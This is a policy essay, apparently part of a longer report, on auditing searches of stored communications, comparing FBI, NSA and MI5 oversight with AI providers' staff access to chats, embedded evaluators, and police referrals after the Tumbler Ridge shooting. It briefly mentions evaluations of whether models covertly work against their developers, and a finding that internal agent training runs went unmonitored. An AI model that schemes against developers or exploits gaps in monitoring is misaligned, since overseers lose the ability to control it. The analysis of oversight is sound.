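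A compromise would let agents run searches freely but require a warrant before they read an American's messages. About 2,100 of the FBI's recorded searches returned something in 2025, and some of those returned only data such as phone numbers. That is far fewer than 7,413, but about eight times the number of proposals for individual orders the FISA Court received that year, so the court would need more judges and staff. The compromise would not solve Klein's problem of the early tip, since an agent who learned that messages existed might still lack probable cause to open them.

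In 2018 Congress adopted a narrow warrant rule, which required the FBI to get a court order before opening the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never asked for one, although auditors had found several cases in which it should have. A warrant rule, like the existing rules, depends on the agency recognising and recording the searches it covers.

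### Who should be able to search inside an AI provider

Many people at an AI provider may have a reason to look through stored conversations. A safety reviewer follows up a flag, a support worker investigates a complaint, an engineer traces a fault and a lawyer answers a court order. There seems to be little public information about how many employees at each company have this access. The access log that Anthropic promises for its most capable models is a good start, but a log of who opened a conversation does not show whether they had a good reason.

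The FBI's experience suggests rules that depend on how far a search reaches beyond an existing flag. In this untested sketch, the outside body is the kind of independent approver and inspector proposed earlier:

| Search | What the employee must show | Who approves it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation around a flag | The flag | Nobody |
| A flagged user's older conversations | Facts that make related misuse likely | A second reviewer |
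| A list of people | Separate facts about each person | A lawyer outside the team |
| A named person with no flag | Specific facts, and why a search is necessary | The outside body, except in emergencies |
| All users, by subject | The misuse sought and the plan for the results | The outside body |

A support worker could search with the user's consent and would only need to record that consent. A search conducted for a lawsuit would need a record of the legal demand and the accounts it covers.

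Default settings matter as much as approval requirements. A support tool should leave out the text of conversations unless the employee asks for it, since a similar change came just before the largest fall in the FBI's searches. The tool should also fill in the account from the case file, because more than half of the FBI searches that failed the legal standard in the audited year were typing errors. It must record a choice from a list the same way it records a typed search, which the FBI's filter did not do.

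Employees should write their own reasons for each search. The FISA Court doubted that a drop-down menu produced real explanations, and the FBI replaced it with a blank text box. The FBI's auditors have since developed a training tool that scores proposed searches for risk, and the tool's developers are exploring machine learning to help staff write the reasons. If a model can turn any request into an acceptable paragraph, the written reasons may again not be real explanations. A provider could let a model point out missing facts but not supply them.

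Choosing the right approver is harder. The 2024 act bars political appointees from approving the FBI's most sensitive searches but gives the deputy director the final say on many of them. The Bureau classed that position as a career job, even though Dan Bongino, who held it until early 2026, came from outside the FBI. Wyden calls both Bongino and his successor partisans and says that sensitive searches more than tripled in 2025 without explanation. He also says the FBI refused the Inspector General's request to keep a list of all requests to the deputy director, including those he turned down. A provider would face a similar conflict if an executive could approve a search for a journalist who had criticised the company. Someone without a stake in the result should decide, and the provider should record refusals as well as approvals.

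### When a model searches by meaning

The FBI's extra rules for US persons apply when someone uses a search term likely to identify one. Just Security explains why this test fails with language models. An analyst could ask a model who is organising a protest, and the model could name a person who has never written the word "protest". Because the question itself names nobody, it might not trigger the requirement for approval, a written reason or an audit.

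Software can run such a search by comparing conversations by meaning, as Clio does, and finding those closest to the question. Alternatively, a model can read the conversations and judge each one. A model working as an agent can also write its own search terms, read the results and try again. It may run hundreds of searches to answer one question, while the employee sees only the question and the answer.

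Goitein proposes a broader definition of a query, which would cover any search that someone performs to find or open US persons' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". This would have covered the FBI's filter. But this definition depends on the searcher's purpose, and an analyst who asks a general question can honestly say he was not looking for any particular American.

A rule based on effect would avoid that difficulty. It would count any operation as a search if it picks out an identifiable person, or that person's conversations, for someone who did not already have them. Typing a name, choosing it from a list and asking a question would all count if they led to the same person. Reporting that 3,000 users had asked about fertiliser would not count, but describing a nurse in Dayton with a brother in prison would, even without her name.

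Nobody can know in advance whose accounts a search by meaning will match, so one approval is not enough. The employee should give a reason before the search, and the software should at first report only how many accounts match. To open an account, the employee would need facts about that account and the approval that the table requires. The record should include the original question, every search the model ran, the accounts it found and those the employee opened. Without that record, an auditor could not check the searches, as happened with the FBI's filter.

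A definition this broad will also cover harmless work. One FBI employee broke the rules 43 times by searching for spam, because the searches were not meant to find foreign intelligence. The court has since approved an exception for finding and marking spam. A provider would need similar exceptions, each limited to a particular task. Running its automated detectors would also count as searching, since they pick out users, but the outside body could approve them during its yearly review of misuse categories. An employee who writes a new question and runs it across every user's conversations has in effect built a new detector, and should need the same approval.

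## Audits and the detection of violations

Rules on storing and searching messages protect people only if someone notices when staff break them. Several groups look for violations at American intelligence agencies, and those furthest from an agency rely mostly on records the agency itself made.

### The layers of audit

Analysts should report their own mistakes to a compliance office inside the agency, which also checks the logs. The Justice Department, the ODNI and the oversight board conduct the outside reviews described earlier, and inspectors general investigate wider failures.

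| Who checks | What they can see | Whom they answer to | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who report themselves | Their own work | Their managers | The agency |
| Agency compliance office | The agency's logs and systems | The agency's head | The agency's head |
| Justice Department and ODNI reviewers | Records of targets, searches and shared reports | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence | Their departments, under civil service rules |
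| Inspector general | Nearly all the agency's records and staff | The agency's head and Congress | The President, who must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
| Oversight board | Classified records on counterterrorism | The President and Congress | The President, but whether he needs a reason is in dispute |

Inspectors general have less protection from dismissal than the law suggests. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required notice. A federal judge later held that this broke the law but did not reinstate them. The Justice Department's Inspector General, who oversees the FBI, kept his post at the time.

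Congress oversees all these bodies, but its members have trouble seeing the evidence. In 2013 they could read the full compliance reports only in a secure room, without taking notes, and fewer than one in ten employed anyone with the clearance to advise them. The 2024 act gave congressional leaders and some of their staff the right to attend FISA Court proceedings. Klein, who defends the system in most respects, told the Senate that the executive branch had added complicated procedures that made this right difficult to use.

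### The NSA's count of its own violations

Gellman (2013), in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*, described the best-known internal audit, which was among the documents that Snowden had leaked to *The Washington Post*. In the year to March 2012, NSA auditors counted 2,776 incidents in which the agency had collected, stored, opened or shared protected communications without authority.

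Most of the incidents were unintended. About one in ten came from a typing error in a search. Another major source was foreigners' mobile phones entering the United States, which the NSA could not quickly detect. The auditors considered these incidents largely unpreventable. The more serious lapses included staff opening or passing on communications without authorization, and automated systems running without safeguards against unlawful collection. Gellman does not divide the total into human and technical errors, which would be hard to do because a typing error that better software would have caught is partly a software fault.

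The audit's incident total is a poor measure of harm because it counted a mistyped search and the unlawful retention of 3,032 files of call records, which the FISA Court had ordered the NSA to destroy, as one incident each. The audit also covered only the Washington area, and three officials told the *Post* that including other sites would have raised the number substantially.

We also can't tell from the trend whether the NSA was becoming more careful. The agency had quadrupled its oversight staff after the violations of 2009, yet the rate of incidents rose through 2011 and early 2012. The agency may have made more mistakes, or its larger oversight staff may have caught more of them. A senior NSA official argued that the number of incidents looks different as a share of everything the agency does. He was right that the count should be compared with the total, but a low error rate across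 a vast number of operations can still affect many people.

The count left out some mistakes. In 2008 the NSA intercepted a "large number" of calls from Washington because a programming error confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's international code, 20. The review that described the error did not go to the agency's oversight staff. The NSA decided it did not have to report the error because it involved only data about the calls, not what people said. Training material also told analysts to leave "extraneous information" out of the forms that outside overseers would read. The senior official replied that overseers could see the full details elsewhere. That may be true, but they would have had to know which details to ask for.

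Senator Dianne Feinstein chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, the main congressional check on the agency, but she had not received the 2012 audit until the *Post* asked her staff about it.

Deliberate misuse is harder to find than a typing error because the person responsible has a reason to hide it. In September 2013, the NSA's Inspector General told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases of deliberate misuse since 2003, many of which involved employees spying on partners or former partners. Several were discovered only because the employee confessed, some during a lie detector test. In another case, auditors caught a new analyst within days of his search for a former girlfriend's email addresses.

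The oversight board's 2023 report described an NSA analyst who had twice searched Section 702 data for people the analyst had met through an online dating service. Klein's statement that nobody has documented a case of intentional abuse of Section 702 therefore seems too strong. Intentional abuse appears to be very rare, at least among the violations that auditors have found.

### The review of 29 FISA applications

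The Justice Department's Inspector General found serious errors in the Carter Page applications and wanted to know whether such errors were unusual. An FBI rule known as the Woods Procedures made it possible to check, because it required agents to keep a supporting document on file for every factual claim in an application.

The Inspector General's staff chose 29 applications that eight FBI field offices had prepared between 2014 and 2019 to monitor US persons. In March 2020, the Inspector General reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of them. His staff compared the other 25 with their files and found apparent errors or unsupported claims in every one, with an average of about 20 per application.

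Those figures made the FBI look worse than the follow-up did. When the Inspector General completed his audit in September 2021, he counted more than 400 failures to follow the Woods Procedures across the 29 applications. By then, however, the Justice Department had reported 209 errors in those applications to the FISA Court and considered only four of the errors material. The Inspector General also learned that files were missing or incomplete for about 180 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had approved since 2015.

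The evidence doesn't suggest that most surveillance applications were as bad as those targeting Carter Page, but it doesn't rule out similar failures. An auditor who compares an application with its file can catch an unsupported claim, but not a fact that the agent left out of both, and the most damaging errors in the Page case were omissions.

FBI and Justice Department lawyers had reviewed applications for years before this. Their reports on 42 applications from the same eight offices listed about 390 problems, but the FBI had not studied the reports for patterns. It also told the offices in advance which applications the reviewers would check, so agents could assemble any missing files. When staff can prepare for an audit in this way, the results may not show how well they normally follow the rules.

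### MI5 and the data it could not control

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, broke its rules for years while subject to both approval and inspection. British law requires MI5 to limit who can see and copy the material it obtains under warrants, and to delete it when it is no longer needed. MI5 could not reliably do this in one of its main computer environments. Staff could not be sure how many copies existed, who had opened them or whether anyone had deleted them on time.

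People inside MI5 knew about the risk long before its overseers did. In early 2019, MI5 described the problem to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who leads the commissioners and their inspectors. He sent inspectors and concluded that MI5's handling of the material had been "undoubtedly unlawful". He compared its position to that of a failing school in special measures. The public learned the details that June, when the civil rights group Liberty obtained documents in a court case against the government.

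Liberty and another group, Privacy International, then took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence agencies. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held material unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019, and that its senior managers should have dealt with the failings urgently. It also found that successive Home Secretaries had approved warrants unlawfully from December 2016, because they had not made adequate enquiries about signs of these failings. The tribunal declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, citing the damage to national security.

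The MI5 case counts against the earlier suggestion about AI that combining approval with inspection would prevent an overseer from relying on the organisation's own description. Inspectors visited MI5 regularly and did not find the problem, and judges approved warrants on the assumption that the storage rules worked. Combining the two roles still helped after MI5 reported the problem, because the commissioner could refuse further warrants until he was satisfied with the repairs. But inspectors will not find stray copies of data by reading warrant files, so someone has to examine the storage systems.

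### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of the searches in a log is improper, and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one improper search is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of searches are improper, an auditor who checks 300 at random will find at least one improper search about 95 percent of the time. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a small team can audit a large agency. If the auditor finds no improper searches among the 300, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent.

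Rarer problems need more checks:

| Share of searches that are improper | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every improper search. If she recognises only half, the 95 percent in the first row falls to 78 percent. When the written reason for a search is vague, she may not be able to tell whether the search was proper.

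Random samples are good at finding common carelessness but poor at finding one dishonest employee. If an employee makes ten improper searches in a log of a million, an auditor would have to check about a quarter of the log for a 95 percent chance of finding any of them. Checking where misuse is likely takes much less work, for example at searches for colleagues, people in the news or anyone who shares an employee's address. But an auditor cannot estimate the overall error rate from these targeted checks alone, so an organisation needs both kinds of check.

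Auditors can check every search instead of a sample if there are few enough. The 2024 act requires an audit of all FBI searches, which is practical for several thousand search terms a year but would have been very difficult for the nearly three million in 2021. The FBI's reforms led staff to search less, which also made the searches easier to audit.

Sampling a log cannot detect searches that the log omits. In the formula, *p* is the improper share of *logged* searches, so if every improper search goes through a tool that keeps no record, *p* is zero and an auditor who reads the entire log will find nothing wrong. The FBI's filtering tools created such a gap. If 1 percent of logged searches are improper, doubling a sample from 300 to 600 raises the chance of finding at least one from 95 to almost 100 percent, while closing a gap in the log may reveal a problem that no sample could have found.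 Auditors should check that the log is complete before they sample it. They can run test searches through every tool and see whether each one appears, or compare the log with the database's count of the records it has released. Tamper-evident logs let auditors detect changed entries, but not searches that the software never recorded.

### How oversight bodies weaken

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was fragile even when it had enough members. The Biden-era Just Security essay *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* recommended the board as a model for overseeing the government's secret uses of AI, but also listed its weaknesses. At the end of 2023, the board had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million to cover all of American counterterrorism. Only the chair worked full time, and only one member had ever served a full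 six-year term. The board also needed the Attorney General's help to subpoena anyone outside the executive branch.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs three members to open an investigation or issue a report. On January 27, 2025, President Trump fired its three Democratic members without giving a cause, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Federal district judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009 as a FISA Court judge, ruled that the firings were unlawful. The government appealed. *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive* (Eddington, 2026) said in April that the appeal was on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar case about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission.

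Officials campaigning to renew Section 702 in 2026 circulated a booklet that still showed the board as a working part of the oversight system. They also circulated the board's new report on the programme, which Eddington, a critic of the programme at the Cato Institute, regards as the work of Williams alone. Senator Wyden complained that the report omitted a secret legal interpretation affecting Americans' privacy, which the board had discussed in a classified annex to its 2023 report. Whether or not the omission was justified, a fuller board might have included a member who objected to it. The dissents to the 2014 telephone report gave readers two informed views of the same secret evidence, which a single member cannot do.

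In May 2025, during the same period, FBI Director Kash Patel closed the Office of Internal Auditing, which the bureau had set up in 2020 to check its compliance with surveillance rules. He gave its work to the Inspection Division, which mainly investigates misconduct and shootings by agents. Eddington credits the auditing office with uncovering the 278,000 improper searches, although Justice Department reviewers had been reporting violations to the FISA Court for years.

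The Justice Department must still do its own audits. It is hard to judge how much harm the closure has done, because the Inspector General's findings on FBI searches cover only the first year under the 2024 act, and that year ended just before the closure.

Neither change required Congress to repeal a rule. The law still provides for a five-member board, and the FBI still has someone responsible for internal audits. If an overseer stops working when a few people leave, the organisation it oversees, or that organisation's political superiors, can easily get rid of it. Letting members stay until their successors arrive and the remaining members continue investigations without a quorum would reduce the risk, but neither would help much against a president who can fire members at will.

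### Who audits AI providers

No outside body seems to publish regular audits of how AI providers' staff search and read users' conversations, though two kinds of outsider come close to doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm describes its examination of a provider's security for business customers to read. The auditor tests a sample of the company's controls, such as removing employees' access to data when they change jobs. The company chooses and pays the auditor, helps set the scope, and usually shows the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. The auditor can confirm that a reviewer had permission to open a conversation and still not check whether she had a good reason.

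European privacy regulators have much stronger powers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, they can audit companies, enter their premises and demand any personal data they need. Governments can dismiss a regulator's members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job, which is better protection than any American overseer in the table above has. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, shortly after a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy about a month later, after making changes. The regulator acted in response to a visible failure and doubts about OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data, without having audited staff searches.

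In autumn 2026 a third kind of outsider, the independent evaluator, began working inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had promised in September to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, had started. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

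OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week project is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request to see more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge.

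### What the evaluators may publish

The first major test of Anthropic's terms came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

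Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so the number of redactions is a bad measure of how open the company is.

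Under OpenAI's terms, the company can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Intelligence agencies similarly show secret reports to congressional committees, but voters do not elect the members of OpenAI's committee.

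Apollo Research is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, but it could also prevent it from publishing an employee's account of something that left no record. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can state when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential. Readers of the NSA's public compliance reports got much less information, because whole pages of statistics were blacked out.

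### Whether user privacy is within their scope

The announced subjects all concern the models and their development:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models, including how far AI speeds up its research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour, alignment and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
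| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of its own alignment tests |

None of these covers which users' conversations employees search, whether they have good reasons for searching them, or how long the company keeps what they find. Accenture's safeguard tests might include misuse detectors. Even then, evaluators would probably ask what dangerous use the detectors miss, while a privacy auditor would also ask how many innocent people they flag.

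Embedded evaluation could also cover privacy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) expects embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and they could similarly verify promises about who may read a conversation. METR has already shown that outsiders can find gaps in monitoring. When it tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, it found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at the start of the exercise. An auditor with similar access could look for employee searches that leave no record.

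Such an auditor would also need more independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, and that its staff's social ties to AI company employees would disqualify an accountant. He wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but his point about authority still holds because no law requires Anthropic to let METR stay. Payment from the audited company is another problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, so direct payment is avoidable, at least for a small project.

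A privacy auditor would be one more stranger with access to people's conversations. She can begin most of the work without reading any of them, by checking that every tool keeps a log and reviewing who searched for whom and what reason they gave. She could then open a random sample of the conversations that employees had read, with names removed, and record each one she opens in a log that someone else checks.

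## Reporting users to the police

In early 2026, neither American nor Canadian law required a provider to report a threat of violence to the police, so each company decided for itself. In the best-known case, OpenAI decided not to report a user who later killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated detectors flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, cited in Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, some raised alarms, and the company debated what to do. It banned the account but did not call the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

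Eight months later the user, then 18, killed eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She injured about 25 others and then killed herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the authorities only after the attack. Once her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, although it had a system for catching banned users who return. It told the police about that account too. The ban apparently did not keep her off ChatGPT, but it meant the company could no longer monitor her use of the one account its staff had worried about.

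A report to the police in 2025 might not have saved anyone. As Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had answered several mental health calls at her home, and she had been hospitalized against her will more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, had petitioned to get them back. But if officers thought of her mainly as a danger to herself, a report that she was writing about shooting people would have told them something new, and it might have affected what they did about the guns.

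Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24, and one of them complained that it had offered no substantial new safety measures. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. OpenAI promised to keep improving its criteria for referrals with the Canadian government and outside experts, and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised that ChatGPT would direct users in distress to local help. The company would get better at spotting banned users who came back, and would periodically review how sensitive its violence detectors were.

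In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* noted that the company's long post on violence a few days later did not mention the town.

### The old threshold and the new one

OpenAI changed its test for referring users to the police from one based on planning to one based on risk. The table compares both versions with the American law on emergency disclosures and the wording in Bill C-34, which the Canadian parliament is considering.

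| Standard | What must be present | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | A referral |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user names no target, means or time | A referral |
| US Stored Communications Act | Good-faith belief that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | The company may disclose messages |
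| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Official guidelines on when the company "should" notify the police |

Under the old test, OpenAI could decide not to report someone who wrote about shooting people but never mentioned a victim, a weapon or a day, because a reviewer could not point to a plan. Reviewers can now decide that such a person is dangerous anyway, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. That is easy to believe now that the account's owner is known to have killed eight people, but it is little help in estimating how many other accounts would look just as alarming to a reviewer who did not know what happened next.

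The new test still requires the risk to be imminent, though it is hard to see how a reviewer can judge this when the user has given no date. The test is also harder to audit, because an auditor can check whether a conversation mentions a target but has much less evidence for judging whether an expert was right to worry.

American law limits how far companies can loosen their test for reporting users. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from giving customers' messages to the government, with an exception for emergencies. Van Dort treats chatbot companies as covered by the act. If she is right, a company would struggle to justify a voluntary report after concluding that nobody is in immediate danger.

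O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which may have been before the attack. She did not say when the new test took effect. If it was before February, reviewing old bans might have alerted the police to the account in time. According to Diab, OpenAI agreed to re-examine past cases only in March. A provider that lowers its threshold should review past bans straight away, at least recent ones involving violence.

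### Referrals since Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI disclosed on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company did not disclose which countries the reports went to, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also gave no figures on false alarms, though it has promised a regular safety report from early 2027.

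Two referrals a day is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. American law does require providers to report child sexual exploitation they know about, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The two totals don't show which problem is more common, because software can match known illegal images but has to interpret a threat. The low number of police referrals suggests that OpenAI still reports only cases its reviewers find serious. But people planning violence are so rare that even careful reviewers can be wrong about most of those they report, and the total doesn't show how often they are.

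OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo takes the details from a Kyrgyz news site that credits the BBC, so they are third-hand and deserve some caution.

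According to that account, OpenAI told the FBI about the man, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

If he spent those 54 days in custody without a break, he was arrested around June 20, and the referral came before the quarter covered by the total OpenAI was announcing. The case is also weak evidence of a disrupted plot, because so far it has led only to an arrest and a conditional release. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, he spent those 54 days in custody because of something he typed to a chatbot.

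ChatGPT's replies could help to show which it was. The meaning of a description of a killing depends on whether the user brought it up himself or the model had just offered to write the next scene of a story. The replies could also hurt the man's defence, for example if ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to get help and he had gone back to the details of the attack. Investigators who have only the man's messages have to guess what ChatGPT said.

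### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act in *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), four months after the killings. The Act applies to publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and have a minimum number of users, which the cabinet will set later. General assistants such as ChatGPT probably qualify.

If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The same rule applies to suicide and self-harm.

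Under the bill, a new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, what information to send and how. Each company must also give the Commission a "digital safety plan" that describes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The plan must include the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The company must publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation.

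None of this requires companies to report users to the police. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* reads the bill as requiring them to publish their policies and statistics instead. A company could apparently file a plan that says it never contacts the police, but the plan would be public, and Legal 500 warns that published plans could help people bring class actions. A company that ignored its own published criteria before an attack would be vulnerable to such a suit, so companies have a reason to report when in doubt.

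The bill also lets later regulations add measures for when users express an intention to hurt someone, and that power looks broad enough to include compulsory reports. The guidelines could increase the number of referrals too, because they will cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury, even if the danger isn't imminent. However, the Commission could recommend reports in only some of those cases.

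Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group that wants Parliament to reject the bill, argues that a company cannot find every dangerous conversation without examining all of them. Hannaford is right about this, because although the bill states that it requires no proactive search for harmful content, a chatbot can hardly react to a threat that no software has recognised. Still, the chatbot could interrupt a conversation and suggest a crisis line without any employee reading the exchange or the company keeping a record of the flag. Hannaford also describes this rule as sending conversations to crisis services, but the bill directs users to those services without passing on their conversations.

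His concern about the police is better founded. He argues that referrals could give officers private messages that would otherwise require a judge's permission to obtain. He cites a 2014 ruling in which Canada's Supreme Court required a warrant for an internet subscriber's details, even if the company was willing to hand them over. In that case the police had asked for the details, whereas a chatbot company would be volunteering the messages. But a company following official guidelines is not acting entirely on its own initiative, and a court might take that into account.

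The Canadian Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) is a Charter Statement, which sets out how the bill may affect rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. According to the statement, a law that authorises a search must be reasonable and intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. Charter Statements inform parliamentary debate and are not legal opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

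As of December 5, 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left. The committee will consider amendments in the new year, and the government can use its majority to decide which ones pass, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The main disputes have been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, so the rules on police referrals may get little attention.

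In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told the committee that the bill postpones 50 key decisions and leaves 31 of them to a Commission that does not yet exist. A founder of a Canadian AI safety group said more gently in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out.

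### Should the law require reports?

Two providers can now see the same threat and make opposite decisions, and neither has to explain its choice. Van Dort thinks this leaves the public dependent on the companies' choices, and proposes a duty modelled on American child protection law. All providers would have to send serious threats to a central tipline, and would face penalties if they didn't. Experts there would decide whether to involve the police, so the companies would no longer have to make the hardest judgements. Van Dort adds that the European Union already requires large online platforms to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life or safety, so many of the same companies should find it easy to adapt.

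Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, accepts that Canadian law makes doctors report suspected child abuse and banks report suspicious transactions. He thinks AI companies differ because they would have to predict what a person will do from fragments of text. Professional threat assessors look at a person's history, abilities and access to weapons, and still find prediction difficult. A company that feared penalties would report anything ambiguous to the police, who would have to sort through it.

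The Tumbler Ridge case partly supports him, since the police had the context that OpenAI lacked. But it also supports sending them the fragment, because officers who knew about the guns and the hospital stays could have made more of those posts than a reviewer who knew about neither. Most referrals, though, would concern people the police know nothing about, and officers would have to visit them to find out more. OpenAI has raised the danger of such visits, and Van Dort acknowledges that a startled person may react badly and that somebody could get seriously hurt.

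Diab and Hannaford both expect people to stop discussing sensitive subjects with chatbots if they think the police may read what they write. Neither offers evidence of how many would stop. The effect is plausible and could be worst for people who have violent thoughts but don't intend to act on them, and who would benefit from being steered towards help. Some of this harm exists already, because OpenAI refers users to the police even though no law requires it to.

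Geist makes the strongest privacy objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, published in March, before Bill C-34. He compares a chatbot prompt to an email, a text message or a search, and asks why it should get less protection. Canada's previous online harms bill exempted private messages, after an earlier proposal for monitoring and rapid police reports had caused an outcry. Geist would prefer a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Bill C-34 takes up part of that idea. It also exempts private messages on social media, but not conversations with chatbots.

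A tipline or triage agency would spare the police some false alarms. Canadian banks, for example, report suspicious transactions to the country's financial intelligence agency instead of directly to the police. Diab objects that such an agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. That is a good objection to a law that would cause the scanning, but the large providers already scan. A more practical worry is that the agency would accumulate alarming conversations from mostly harmless people. It would need limits on keeping and searching them, like those for intelligence agencies.

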